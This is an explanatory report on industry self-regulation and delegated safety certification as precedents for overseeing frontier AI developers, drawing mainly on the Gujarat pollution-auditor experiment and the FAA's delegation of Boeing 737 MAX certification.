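# Industry self-regulation and delegated certification in other sectors as precedents for frontier AI

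## How governments hand safety checks to industry

Governments often leave part of the work of checking a dangerous product's safety to the firms that make it. A regulator may let a manufacturer's engineers approve the manufacturer's own design, or a trade association may write a code of conduct for its members. When the firms in an industry set rules for their own conduct and also check that they follow them, this is usually called self-regulation, whether or not a law backs the rules. Aircraft makers, nuclear power stations, chemical companies, banks, stockbrokers, electricity companies and social media platforms have all worked under some version of it, with very mixed results.

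In late 2026, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, still largely check themselves or pick the outsiders who check them. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September has no legal force. Some proposals for changing this arrangement borrow from older industries. For example, Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, wants Congress to turn the Frontier Model Forum, an association that several developers founded in 2023, into a body like the one that polices American stockbrokers.

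### Four arrangements

The word "self-regulation" covers schemes that differ widely in who writes the rules, who checks that firms follow them, and who punishes those that don't.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated certification | A government agency | The firm's own staff, or a private body, on the agency's behalf | The agency |
| Industry code | The industry's association | Often each member checks itself | The association, with expulsion as its last resort |
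| Self-assessment under a supervisor | The agency sets the requirement, the firm designs the method of measurement | The firm measures, the agency reviews the method | The agency |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | A private, industry-funded body, under an agency's oversight | The private body's examiners | The private body, and the agency if it chooses |

In delegated certification, a firm's staff or a private body makes official findings that a product meets the rules. For example, under *49 U.S.C. § 44702*, the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may delegate to "a qualified private person" both the testing that a certificate requires and the issuing of the certificate. The FAA can rescind the delegation, can reopen the private person's decision at any time, and must change or reverse a decision that it finds unreasonable or unwarranted. On paper, the FAA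 therefore keeps final authority. The think tank Brookings, in *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, lists similar schemes in other fields. The US workplace-safety agency, for instance, exempts some employers from routine inspections if they take their own safety measures, and a Department of Agriculture rule moved parts of hog inspection from government workers to slaughterhouse employees.

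An industry code is a set of practices that an association's members promise to follow, and no government agency has to be involved. Its weak point is punishment, because antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another, as King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Under the chemical industry code they studied, members graded their own progress every year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

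Under self-assessment, a firm measures its own risk by its own method and a supervisor relies on the figure. Banks do this when they calculate their risk with in-house models. Legal scholars would class this as "meta-regulation", which Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, defines as deliberate efforts to induce firms to create their own internal regulations. In the best-known form, according to *What is meta-regulation?*, the firm develops its own approach and submits it to the regulator for approval. A firm with several defensible methods may prefer the one that gives a low estimate of its risk.

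A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) comes closest to a government regulator. Hammond (2016), in *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, describes SROs as private organisations that write binding law for their own industries. Every American broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for clients or for itself) must belong to one. These SROs set standards, examine members and enforce the rules, according to the *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees them. The largest, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), can fine a member or permanently bar it from the business. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, as Thomas notes.

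Real schemes do not fit neatly into these categories. For example, the American nuclear industry has its own inspectorate, which has no statutory basis but operates alongside a government regulator.

### Why governments choose them

Firms know things that officials don't. In *Senate Hearing 109-998*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee said that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) got the job of supervising securities markets "for reasons of proximity and technical expertise". Government agencies usually can't match the pay needed to hire that expertise themselves. According to Brookings, the FAA has struggled to attract and keep engineers when companies like Boeing offer higher salaries. A body funded by industry fees isn't bound by government pay scales.

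Speed also matters, because a rule that an agency or legislature writes may be out of date by the time it takes effect. At FINRA, a minor rule change takes effect as soon as the organisation publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A wholesale revision often takes a few months, according to Thomas.

Governments also delegate to save public money. When Congress extended the SRO model to dealers outside the stock exchanges in 1938, it warned, in a passage the SEC quotes, that regulation by government alone would mean "the multiplication of branch offices" and a large increase in public spending. Industry fees now fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

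Industry also tends to like the arrangement. According to the SEC, securities firms preferred less invasive regulation by their peers to direct government control. This preference does not make the other reasons for the arrangement false, but they deserve close scrutiny when the firms themselves offer them.

Complicated technology strengthens the case for leaving checks to the people who understand it, but it also makes it harder for government to tell whether those people are doing the job. Brookings counts technical complexity and thin agency resources among the conditions under which delegation goes wrong. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body, reached a similar view in 1994 after surveying programmes that ranged from stock exchanges to medical laboratories. Effective programmes typically had three features: an industry that was organised, expert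 and motivated to comply; clear rules that a checker could apply objectively; and an agency with enough expertise of its own to audit the work. The programmes that agencies had ended or never started lacked at least one of these. This pattern doesn't prove that the features made programmes effective, but the third is a problem for any government that delegates because it lacks experts.

### The checker's conflict of interest

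A person who checks a firm and also depends on it has a reason to find nothing wrong. This dependence can be a salary, a fee, a seat on the board or the hope of a later job. The conflict is inherent in a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which both serves and polices its members. An SEC study of 1961–1963 concluded that SROs have a natural tendency to protect member firms, and that their enforcement falters when the SEC is not watching closely. An SRO can also depend heavily on one member. The SEC found that a single member paid about 47% of one exchange's transaction charges in 2003.

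An outside auditor still has a conflict of interest if the firm being audited hires them. This arrangement is common. McAllister examined eight programmes at six US federal agencies that rely on private third parties to verify compliance. The best measurement of what can go wrong comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

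Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that the plant chose and paid. Some audits cost only $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the pollution readings, so presumably some auditors didn't take them. Researchers enrolled all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and left a random half under the old system. For the other half, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. They also gave each reading a 20% chance of an unannounced second measurement by an independent team, and in the second year they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

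Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. The plants then polluted less, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the plant did not choose or pay them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Because all four changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, and the researchers caution that other sectors may differ. It is still unusually strong evidence that the terms on which checkers work can determine what they report.

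The government agency that supervises an SRO can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. This can happen without bribery if officials expect to work in the industry one day or hear only from the industry. ACUS therefore wanted groups outside the industry to have access to the agency, so that they could complain about a lax SRO.

### Free-riding, with numbers

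Even with honest checkers, an accident at one company's plant can damage the whole industry, because outsiders often can't tell a careful company from a careless one. King and Lenox describe the industry's members as getting "tarred by the same brush". Where the damage is bad enough, the firms have a shared fate. Barnett and King note that many scholars see this as the origin of self-regulation, since firms band together to restrain conduct that might harm them all. But a shared fate also encourages firms to free-ride, benefiting from others' safety efforts without making their own.

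Suppose that five firms make the same hazardous product. Each has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year unless it spends $12 million that year on safety, which reduces the chance to zero. The first accident in a year costs every firm $100 million through lost customers and harsher laws, and further accidents that year add no further losses. The figures are invented, but the structure comes from *Interdependent Security* by Kunreuther and Heal (2002), which explains why an airline might not screen baggage for bombs if other airlines don't. The example matches the paper's variant for computer networks, where one unprotected machine can compromise all the others.

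The table gives one firm's position, in millions of dollars a year.

| Other firms that skimp | Expected loss if this firm takes care | Expected loss if this firm skimps | What care saves this firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 27.1 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 34.4 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 41.0 | 6.6 |

In the bottom row, for example, if this firm also skimps, the chance that all five firms avoid an accident is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance of losing $100 million.

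Each firm pays the full $12 million for its own care but gets only a fifth of the benefit, which is always worth less than $12 million. Each therefore gains by skimping on care, whatever the others do. All five skimp, and each expects to lose $41 million a year, although spending $12 million apiece would have prevented every accident.

If care cost $8 million instead of $12 million, a firm would take care as long as no more than two others skimped, and would skimp otherwise. The industry would then settle with everyone careful or everyone careless, and firms would mostly need assurance that the others were taking care. An industry association can provide it. Kunreuther and Heal suggest, for instance, that an airline association could tell its members to refuse transferred bags from airlines that don't screen them. A larger firm, with $200 million at stake, would save at least $13 million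 by taking care, so it would pay the full $12 million even if everyone else skimped. King and Lenox make this point about Du Pont, which had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it gained by joining the industry's code regardless of what other firms did.

If care again costs $12 million, but an inspector visits one firm in five at random each year and fines any firm caught skimping $30 million, skimping carries an expected fine of $6 million. Even if all the others skimp, a firm that takes care saves $6.6 million in expected losses and $6 million in expected fines. That total of $12.6 million is more than care costs, so all five firms take care and none is fined.

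But this depends on the inspector reporting what he sees. If he overlooks half of the violations, as an auditor might to keep a client, the expected fine drops to $3 million. Being careful then saves a firm $13 million when all the others are careful, but only $9.6 million when none are. That would be barely enough to keep a careful industry careful, and too little to get firms in a careless industry to change.

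A firm can also avoid a voluntary scheme's penalty by staying out. Nash observes that firms enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining. The scheme may also suffer from adverse selection, since the firms with the worst records have the most to gain from membership, which hides how they differ from the rest. Some members may adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive part.

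King and Lenox set out the case that an industry code can work without penalties. Chief executives may comply to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers, new norms may change what managers want, and firms may benefit from sharing good practice. Sharing good practice works best where safety also saves the firm money, but free-riding was never much of a threat there. King later argues, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

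### Four questions for each case

A government hands over much less authority when it lets a firm run a test than when it lets the firm decide what counts as a pass.

ACUS thought that an agency should keep the power to enforce the rules itself, review everything the private body does and rewrite that body's rules. These powers are of little use without staff to exercise them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American schemes for enforcing security standards and found that compliance was less widespread where institutional capacity, the requirements, verification or enforcement was weak.

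Accidents, emissions and losses are better evidence of whether industry safety checks work than how many firms signed up or how many inspections they passed.

The hardest question, and the one advocates on both sides most often skip, is what would have happened under a different system. If accidents fall after an industry adopts a code, the reason may be better equipment or a new law. If a delegated check fails, a government inspector might have missed the same fault. In the Gujarat experiment, researchers can answer the question because half the plants stayed under the old rules. Outside an experiment, researchers can sometimes compare firms that joined a scheme with similar firms that stayed out, though the two groups may have differed from the start. A single aircraft design or financial crisis has no comparison group, so the answer has to come from what investigators could reconstruct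 afterwards.

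## Boeing's delegated certification of the 737 MAX

Investigators reconstructed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in unusual detail after two of the airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's own employees had done much of the FAA's work of approving the design. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, in which they collected about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. Its judgements are those of one party, but many of its facts come from Boeing's own emails, test results and meeting minutes.

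### How the FAA approves a design

A new airliner needs three kinds of approval in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). A type certificate approves the design after inspections, tests and a review of the engineering data. A production certificate lets the manufacturer build that design for delivery. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

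At the design stage, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets the rules, and the FAA, or someone acting for it, must find that it does.

In 2012, Boeing applied to amend the type certificate that the FAA had issued for the first 737 in 1967, rather than seek a new one for the MAX. It had done the same for earlier models. For an amended certificate, the FAA examines only the changes and whatever they affect. The FAA and Boeing divided the work on the MAX into about 90 certification plans, and the FAA decided which to keep and which to delegate. The process took five years.

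### Who picked and paid the checkers

Federal aviation agencies have delegated checks to private parties since the 1920s. In the 1940s they began appointing individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, as designated engineering representatives. The government chose these engineers itself, and each was in regular contact with an FAA employee who oversaw the work. In 1998 an FAA advisory committee, after consulting industry, recommended authorising whole companies instead. The FAA adopted the idea in 2005 as the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) and had it fully in place by 2009.

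Under an ODA, a company sets up a unit of employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. An experienced company appoints the members of its unit with little FAA involvement. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, then called authorized representatives. Boeing paid their salaries and benefits, and its managers supervised them. FAA policy nevertheless holds that designees doing delegated work are "legally distinct from" their employers and act independently of them.

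The ODA also reduced direct contact between Boeing's representatives and the FAA. FAA specialists had been fielding many questions from the representatives, and the agency wanted fewer, so Boeing managers and advisers began to act as intermediaries. In 2019 the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The panel found that Boeing's representatives could contact FAA engineers directly only on narrow technical questions about how to show compliance, and concluded that this prevented the "free communication" of concerns.

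A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought this check was gone. But the old threat may have been weaker than he remembered. The House committee's staff found that the FAA seldom removed designees, and they describe one case in which the FAA refused to renew a designee's appointment more than three years after it first doubted his work.

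The FAA still issued the type certificate and was supposed to keep the riskiest work, such as safety-critical systems and "new and novel" designs. The international panel counted only 45 employees in the FAA office that did this work for Boeing, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, counted 42. Even with 45 employees, each had about 33 Boeing representatives to oversee.

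The FAA also had trouble choosing what to check, which matters when a small staff oversees a large one. Its overseers often caught minor problems such as paperwork errors rather than hazards that could bring down an aircraft. In 2015 the inspector general reported that the FAA had no sound method for deciding how many people it needed to oversee ODA. The FAA expanded the ODA programme in these years anyway, partly because Congress told it in a 2012 law to improve its certification process.

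In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by a committee that the Secretary of Transportation set up after the crashes to review the FAA's certification process, gives a similar starting point of 35 plans out of 93. It attributes the later changes to the FAA's evolving confidence in the design, in the risk analyses and in Boeing's ability to manage the work.

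These percentages give a plan for a minor part the same weight as a plan for the flight controls, so they don't measure how much of the risk the FAA had delegated. More importantly, the FAA first kept responsibility for the safety documents for one new flight-control function, then delegated that too.

### How MCAS passed

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down when it had risen too far. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted farther forward, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. MCAS acted without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the surface at the tail that tilts the nose up or down.

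MCAS detected a high nose from the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The MAX has two sensors that measure this angle, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor wrongly reported a high nose, MCAS pushed the nose down even when the other sensor showed normal flight. The pilots could bring the nose back up with the trim controls, which also move the stabiliser, but five seconds later MCAS would push it down again and keep doing so as long as the false reading lasted.

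Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders by early 2017 and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Early in the programme, Boeing recognised that MCAS might lead the FAA to require the training.

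In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. He judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such an event within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its authorized representatives knew about it. The House staff found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing maintained that no rule required it to share those documents.

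The finding undercut the basis for Boeing's hazard rating. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, a label that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. Boeing expected pilots to deal with any malfunction, although it had recorded in its own hazard assessments that taking more than 10 seconds to react could be catastrophic. In May 2019 the acting head of the FAA acknowledged to Congress that MCAS should have been classified as safety-critical.

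At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim function, and an authorized representative agreed. A Boeing lawyer later told the House committee that the employees had simply chosen to keep the name MCAS. Its staff replied that, according to the same minutes, the name was for internal use.

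In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

Three months later, Boeing increased MCAS's power to move the stabiliser at low speed, to meet the FAA's requirements on how an aircraft behaves near a stall. It didn't then reassess the system or analyse what would happen if one or more components failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, told the House staff that at the time he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, and he hadn't heard about the simulator result either.

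Within hours of this approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it delete MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission didn't know that Boeing had just made MCAS more powerful, and they found out only after the first crash. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

In June 2016, MCAS worked against a test pilot trying to trim the aircraft. An authorized representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, the two problems that later mattered most. His colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted his concerns. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", made minor adjustments and did not tell the FAA.

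The FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS control logic, in September 2016. It did not know about the more powerful version of MCAS from six months earlier or the representative's warning from three months earlier, which would have been the best reasons not to delegate the review.

That November, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives because the FAA had found signs that managers were putting undue pressure on them. Of those who replied, 39% reported such pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. About a quarter said the pressure came from outside their own reporting line. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee.

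Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the House staff that they knew about the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem. Seven internal audits by Boeing's ODA in 2018 and 2019 found no breach of the rules on pressure, although one recorded doubts that complaints would have any effect. The survey measured perceptions and does not connect any decision about MCAS to a particular manager. Even so, a system that relies on employees to act independently of their employer has a serious problem if two in five respondents feel undue pressure. Congress made interference with ODA staff unlawful in December 2020.

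The FAA issued the amended type certificate on 8 March 2017. In August, Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most of the aircraft it was delivering. The FAA's safety rules did not require the alert, but the approved design included it, so aircraft without a working alert did not conform to their type certificate. An authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing never formally notified the FAA or the airlines, though it mentioned the fault in revised certification documents that October. By the time of the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

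### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, after a mechanic in Bali had fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX, MCAS began pushing the plane's nose down on its flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain didn't record this fix in the maintenance log.

A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

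The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for repeated nose-down commands. By late November its analysts had estimated that, without new software, the design would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the MAX fleet. They concluded that the procedure would contain the risk until July 2019, while Boeing rewrote the software. In January 2019 the FAA began to review how it had certified MCAS. According to the inspector general, the agency first received the full details of how the system worked during this review.

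On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. One sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was about 75 degrees up. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The MAX stayed grounded for 20 months.

Some observers blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air was partly at fault, and the photographs that supposedly documented its sensor repair showed a different aircraft. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and when MCAS was certified, neither crew had a manual that explained it. The safe landing in Jakarta shows that pilots could overcome MCAS, but also how much depended on someone in the cockpit recognising the problem in time.

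### The dispute over blame

The House staff blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of candour, as well as "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight, which they attributed to regulatory capture. They believed the FAA had delegated so much that it could no longer oversee Boeing properly, and that its representatives at Boeing could not act independently of the company.

The Department of Transportation OIG's February 2021 report (AV2021020) was less harsh about individuals. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The process was inadequate because the FAA's guidance did not deal properly with new technology in old aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The OIG also concluded that Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its staff were adequately independent. The FAA accepted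 all 14 of the OIG's recommendations.

The Special Committee called delegation appropriate and effective and recommended keeping it, though it wanted ODA units to be completely independent when they act for the FAA. Its mandate was to improve the system and "not find fault", so its silence about individual failings is weak evidence that there were none.

The committee also pointed to the safety of American aviation, where deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. These figures cannot show how well the FAA checked the MAX, because they cover American airlines and both MAX crashes happened to foreign ones. The fall in deaths also had many causes, including better technology and pilot training.

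One way to test these accounts is to ask who was responsible for each failure and what the FAA knew at the time.

| Failure | Who was responsible for the task | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing kept the simulator result to itself | Boeing, whose representatives had no duty to pass it on | Nothing, as far as the House staff could find |
| The pilots' manual left out MCAS | FAA officials, who approved the deletion | Not that MCAS had become more powerful |
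| Boeing dismissed the warning of June 2016 | Boeing's engineers and test pilots | Nothing |
| The FAA could not independently judge the safety case for MCAS | First the FAA, then Boeing's ODA | Only part of how MCAS worked |
| The MAX kept flying after the first crash | The FAA | Its own estimate of about 15 crashes without a fix |

Delegation is most to blame for the failure of warnings inside Boeing to reach the FAA. The representatives were competent enough to notice both MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation. Unlike the Gujarat auditors who reported false readings, they raised real concerns with their employer, but the ODA did not require them to take those concerns to the FAA or make it easy to do so. The international panel thought that FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. This judgement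 is counterfactual but plausible, since a Boeing engineer had already seen part of the danger.

FAA staff approved the deletion from the manual without a fact that Boeing had and did not give them. The agency had kept this decision for itself, so it could have made the same mistake even if it had delegated nothing.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, a deception that left information about the system out of aircraft manuals and pilot-training materials. In January 2021 Boeing entered into a deferred prosecution agreement and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion to the airlines that had bought the MAX, and $500 million to a fund for the victims' beneficiaries. The agreement did not by itself end the case, because under deferred prosecution the charge stays open while the company meets certain conditions.

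Delegation also does not explain the decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash, when the FAA had its own estimate of the danger. The House staff also describe FAA managers overruling the agency's own specialists and siding with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Bringing the work back inside the agency would not have helped in those cases, because its own managers made the decisions.

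The OIG found that everyone followed the process, which explains how a dangerous aircraft could be certified without an obvious breach of the rules. In several cases, the representatives also broke no rule by staying silent. But this does not settle whether Boeing should have had to seek a new type certificate. The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed about this, and each expert said a new certificate would not have led to more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. The people it consulted included FAA and Boeing staff who had worked on the certification and were therefore partly assessing their own work.

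The House staff thought a full review might have exposed how MCAS affected the rest of the aircraft. The Special Committee has the better argument on the narrower question of whether the FAA needed a full review to examine MCAS, because an amended certificate already required it to examine changes such as MCAS. But treating the MAX as a variant of an old aircraft also encouraged Boeing to present MCAS as a small addition, and the Special Committee itself wanted the FAA to look harder at how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft.

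The evidence against Boeing's ODA is much stronger than the evidence against delegation in general. In 2021, thirteen companies could certify their own designs under the programme, but the House staff investigated only Boeing. The international panel did not review the other companies exhaustively, but it observed that letting a company accept its own certification plans, as the FAA had done with Boeing, did not appear to be common.

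Direct FAA review had also failed before. In 2013 the FAA grounded the 787 after two battery failures. Accident investigators later found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed this omission in its own review of the assessment.

More involvement would probably have made the FAA more likely to catch the faults in MCAS, especially if its engineers had seen the simulator result and the warning of June 2016. But the FAA chose which plans to keep rather than delegate based partly on what Boeing told it early in the process. It had 24 engineers for all of Boeing's airliners, so it could not have examined everything closely, and Boeing's description of MCAS gave those engineers little reason to examine it first.

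## What the FAA took back from Boeing and later returned

After the two MAX crashes, Congress tightened the rules under which the FAA lets manufacturers approve their own designs, and those rules are still in force. The FAA separately stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for newly built MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA returned that authority in July 2026, after a trial in which it and Boeing took turns issuing the certificates.

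### The 2020 Act

In a 2018 law, Congress pushed the FAA to delegate more, telling it to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's ODA manual, with some exceptions. Congress deleted that instruction in December 2020, when it passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

Under the Act, anyone a design company selects for its ODA unit from January 2022 onwards needs the FAA's approval. But Boeing still picks the candidates and pays their salaries, so the Act is a much weaker reform than the Gujarat experiment, which took both powers away from the plants.

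The Act is also meant to get warnings from these employees to the FAA. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, it requires the agency to appoint safety advisors who stay in contact with them throughout a certification project. A 2022 policy, described in the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, lets the employees speak to FAA officials at any time. Boeing's representatives lacked such a channel when one of them raised concerns about MCAS in 2016.

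The Act's ban on interference covers putting undue pressure on these employees and giving them work unrelated to certification. The FAA can fine supervisors who violate the ban, and companies must investigate every allegation and report the result to the agency. This reporting process worked badly at first. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported. The FAA had closed only 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for longer. Boeing had often left out details the FAA needed to judge the company's investigations, and the FAA hadn't enforced its requirement to provide them.

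Under Section 106 of the Act, except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate a finding on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. For MCAS, this would have meant examining Boeing's assumption that pilots would cope with a malfunction. But the rule only helps if someone recognises that a feature is critical, and that same assumption was Boeing's reason for not classifying MCAS as critical.

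Two other mechanisms partly make up for this weakness. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the agency's 2023 draft policy also covers later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. Boeing's decision in 2016 to make MCAS more powerful looks like such a change. The FAA also uses technical advisory boards of specialists who are independent of the project they review. These boards look for new features whose failure could be catastrophic and check whether the FAA's own project staff missed anything important. The FAA used one when it recertified the MAX and has another for the 777X, Boeing's new long-haul aircraft.

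Other parts of the Act took effect slowly. Congress wanted manufacturers to adopt safety management systems within four years. These are formal procedures for finding hazards before they cause accidents, and they had to include confidential reporting by employees, with summaries for the FAA at least twice a year. The FAA issued its rule in April 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until May 2027, more than two years past Congress's deadline.

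Closer scrutiny also slowed certification. Broderick writes in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* that approvals of new products are taking longer than ever, partly because of the Act. In July 2026, more than nine years after the FAA certified the first MAX, it still hadn't certified the shorter MAX 7 or the larger MAX 10, and the 777X was also late. Shepardson (2026) reports in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* that FAA head Bryan Bedford expected to approve the MAX 7 that summer and the MAX 10 by the end of the year.

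It's hard to say how much of this delay the Act caused, or how much it improved safety. A thorough review takes time even when it finds nothing, and nobody can count any crashes it prevented. The main argument for the Act is that several of its provisions address specific failures in the certification of MCAS.

### The missing bolts

While Congress dealt with designs, the FAA allowed only its own employees to issue the airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. It left the rest of Boeing's ODA in place.

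| Period | Who issued certificates for the 737 MAX | Who issued certificates for the 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 November 2019 | Boeing | Boeing |
| 26 November 2019 to 14 February 2022 | FAA | Boeing |
| 15 February 2022 to 28 September 2025 | FAA | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 to 19 July 2026 | FAA, with Boeing issuing some in alternate weeks | FAA, with Boeing issuing some in alternate weeks |
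| From 20 July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

The 787's problem was production quality. Sections of its fuselage didn't fit together closely enough, though the gaps were tiny. A manufacturer is supposed to do a "first article inspection" to show that its process can produce a part that matches the design. The Inspector General found that only one of seven fuselage sections had a complete inspection, and that section was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it made. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed how many inspections were incomplete.

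In August 2023, FAA officials began the process of returning the certificates to Boeing. The official who drafted the request reported steady improvement in the aircraft. The Inspector General ran a regression on that official's 737 data and found that the average number of issues per inspection had instead risen by 0.091 a month since December 2020, a total increase of nearly three issues per aircraft. More experienced inspectors might have been finding more faults, so the rise doesn't prove that the aircraft got worse, but the data are poor support for a claim of improvement. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections.

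The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for returning the authority, but it couldn't produce them. The managers behind the request also didn't know about the open investigations into undue pressure. Other FAA managers said such pressure is most likely at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before it can deliver an aircraft.

Senior officials hadn't yet approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit the airline doesn't use. Everyone on board survived. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to repair damaged rivets and closed it without the bolts that hold it in place.

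Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, when only FAA employees could issue its airworthiness certificate. A government inspector had therefore approved an aircraft with a potentially deadly fault. By the final inspection, the cabin wall presumably hid the fact that the bolts were missing.

In its final findings of June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. It also blamed the FAA, finding that the agency's surveillance and audits had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with that process.

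The Inspector General's audit helps explain how the FAA could miss them. The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required 54. But inspectors largely decided what to look at, often chose processes they already knew, and rarely visited outside the first shift on weekdays. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, some of which only happen on other shifts. Boeing disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 violations on record for those years, so the FAA learned about most of them from Boeing, even when it was issuing the certificates.

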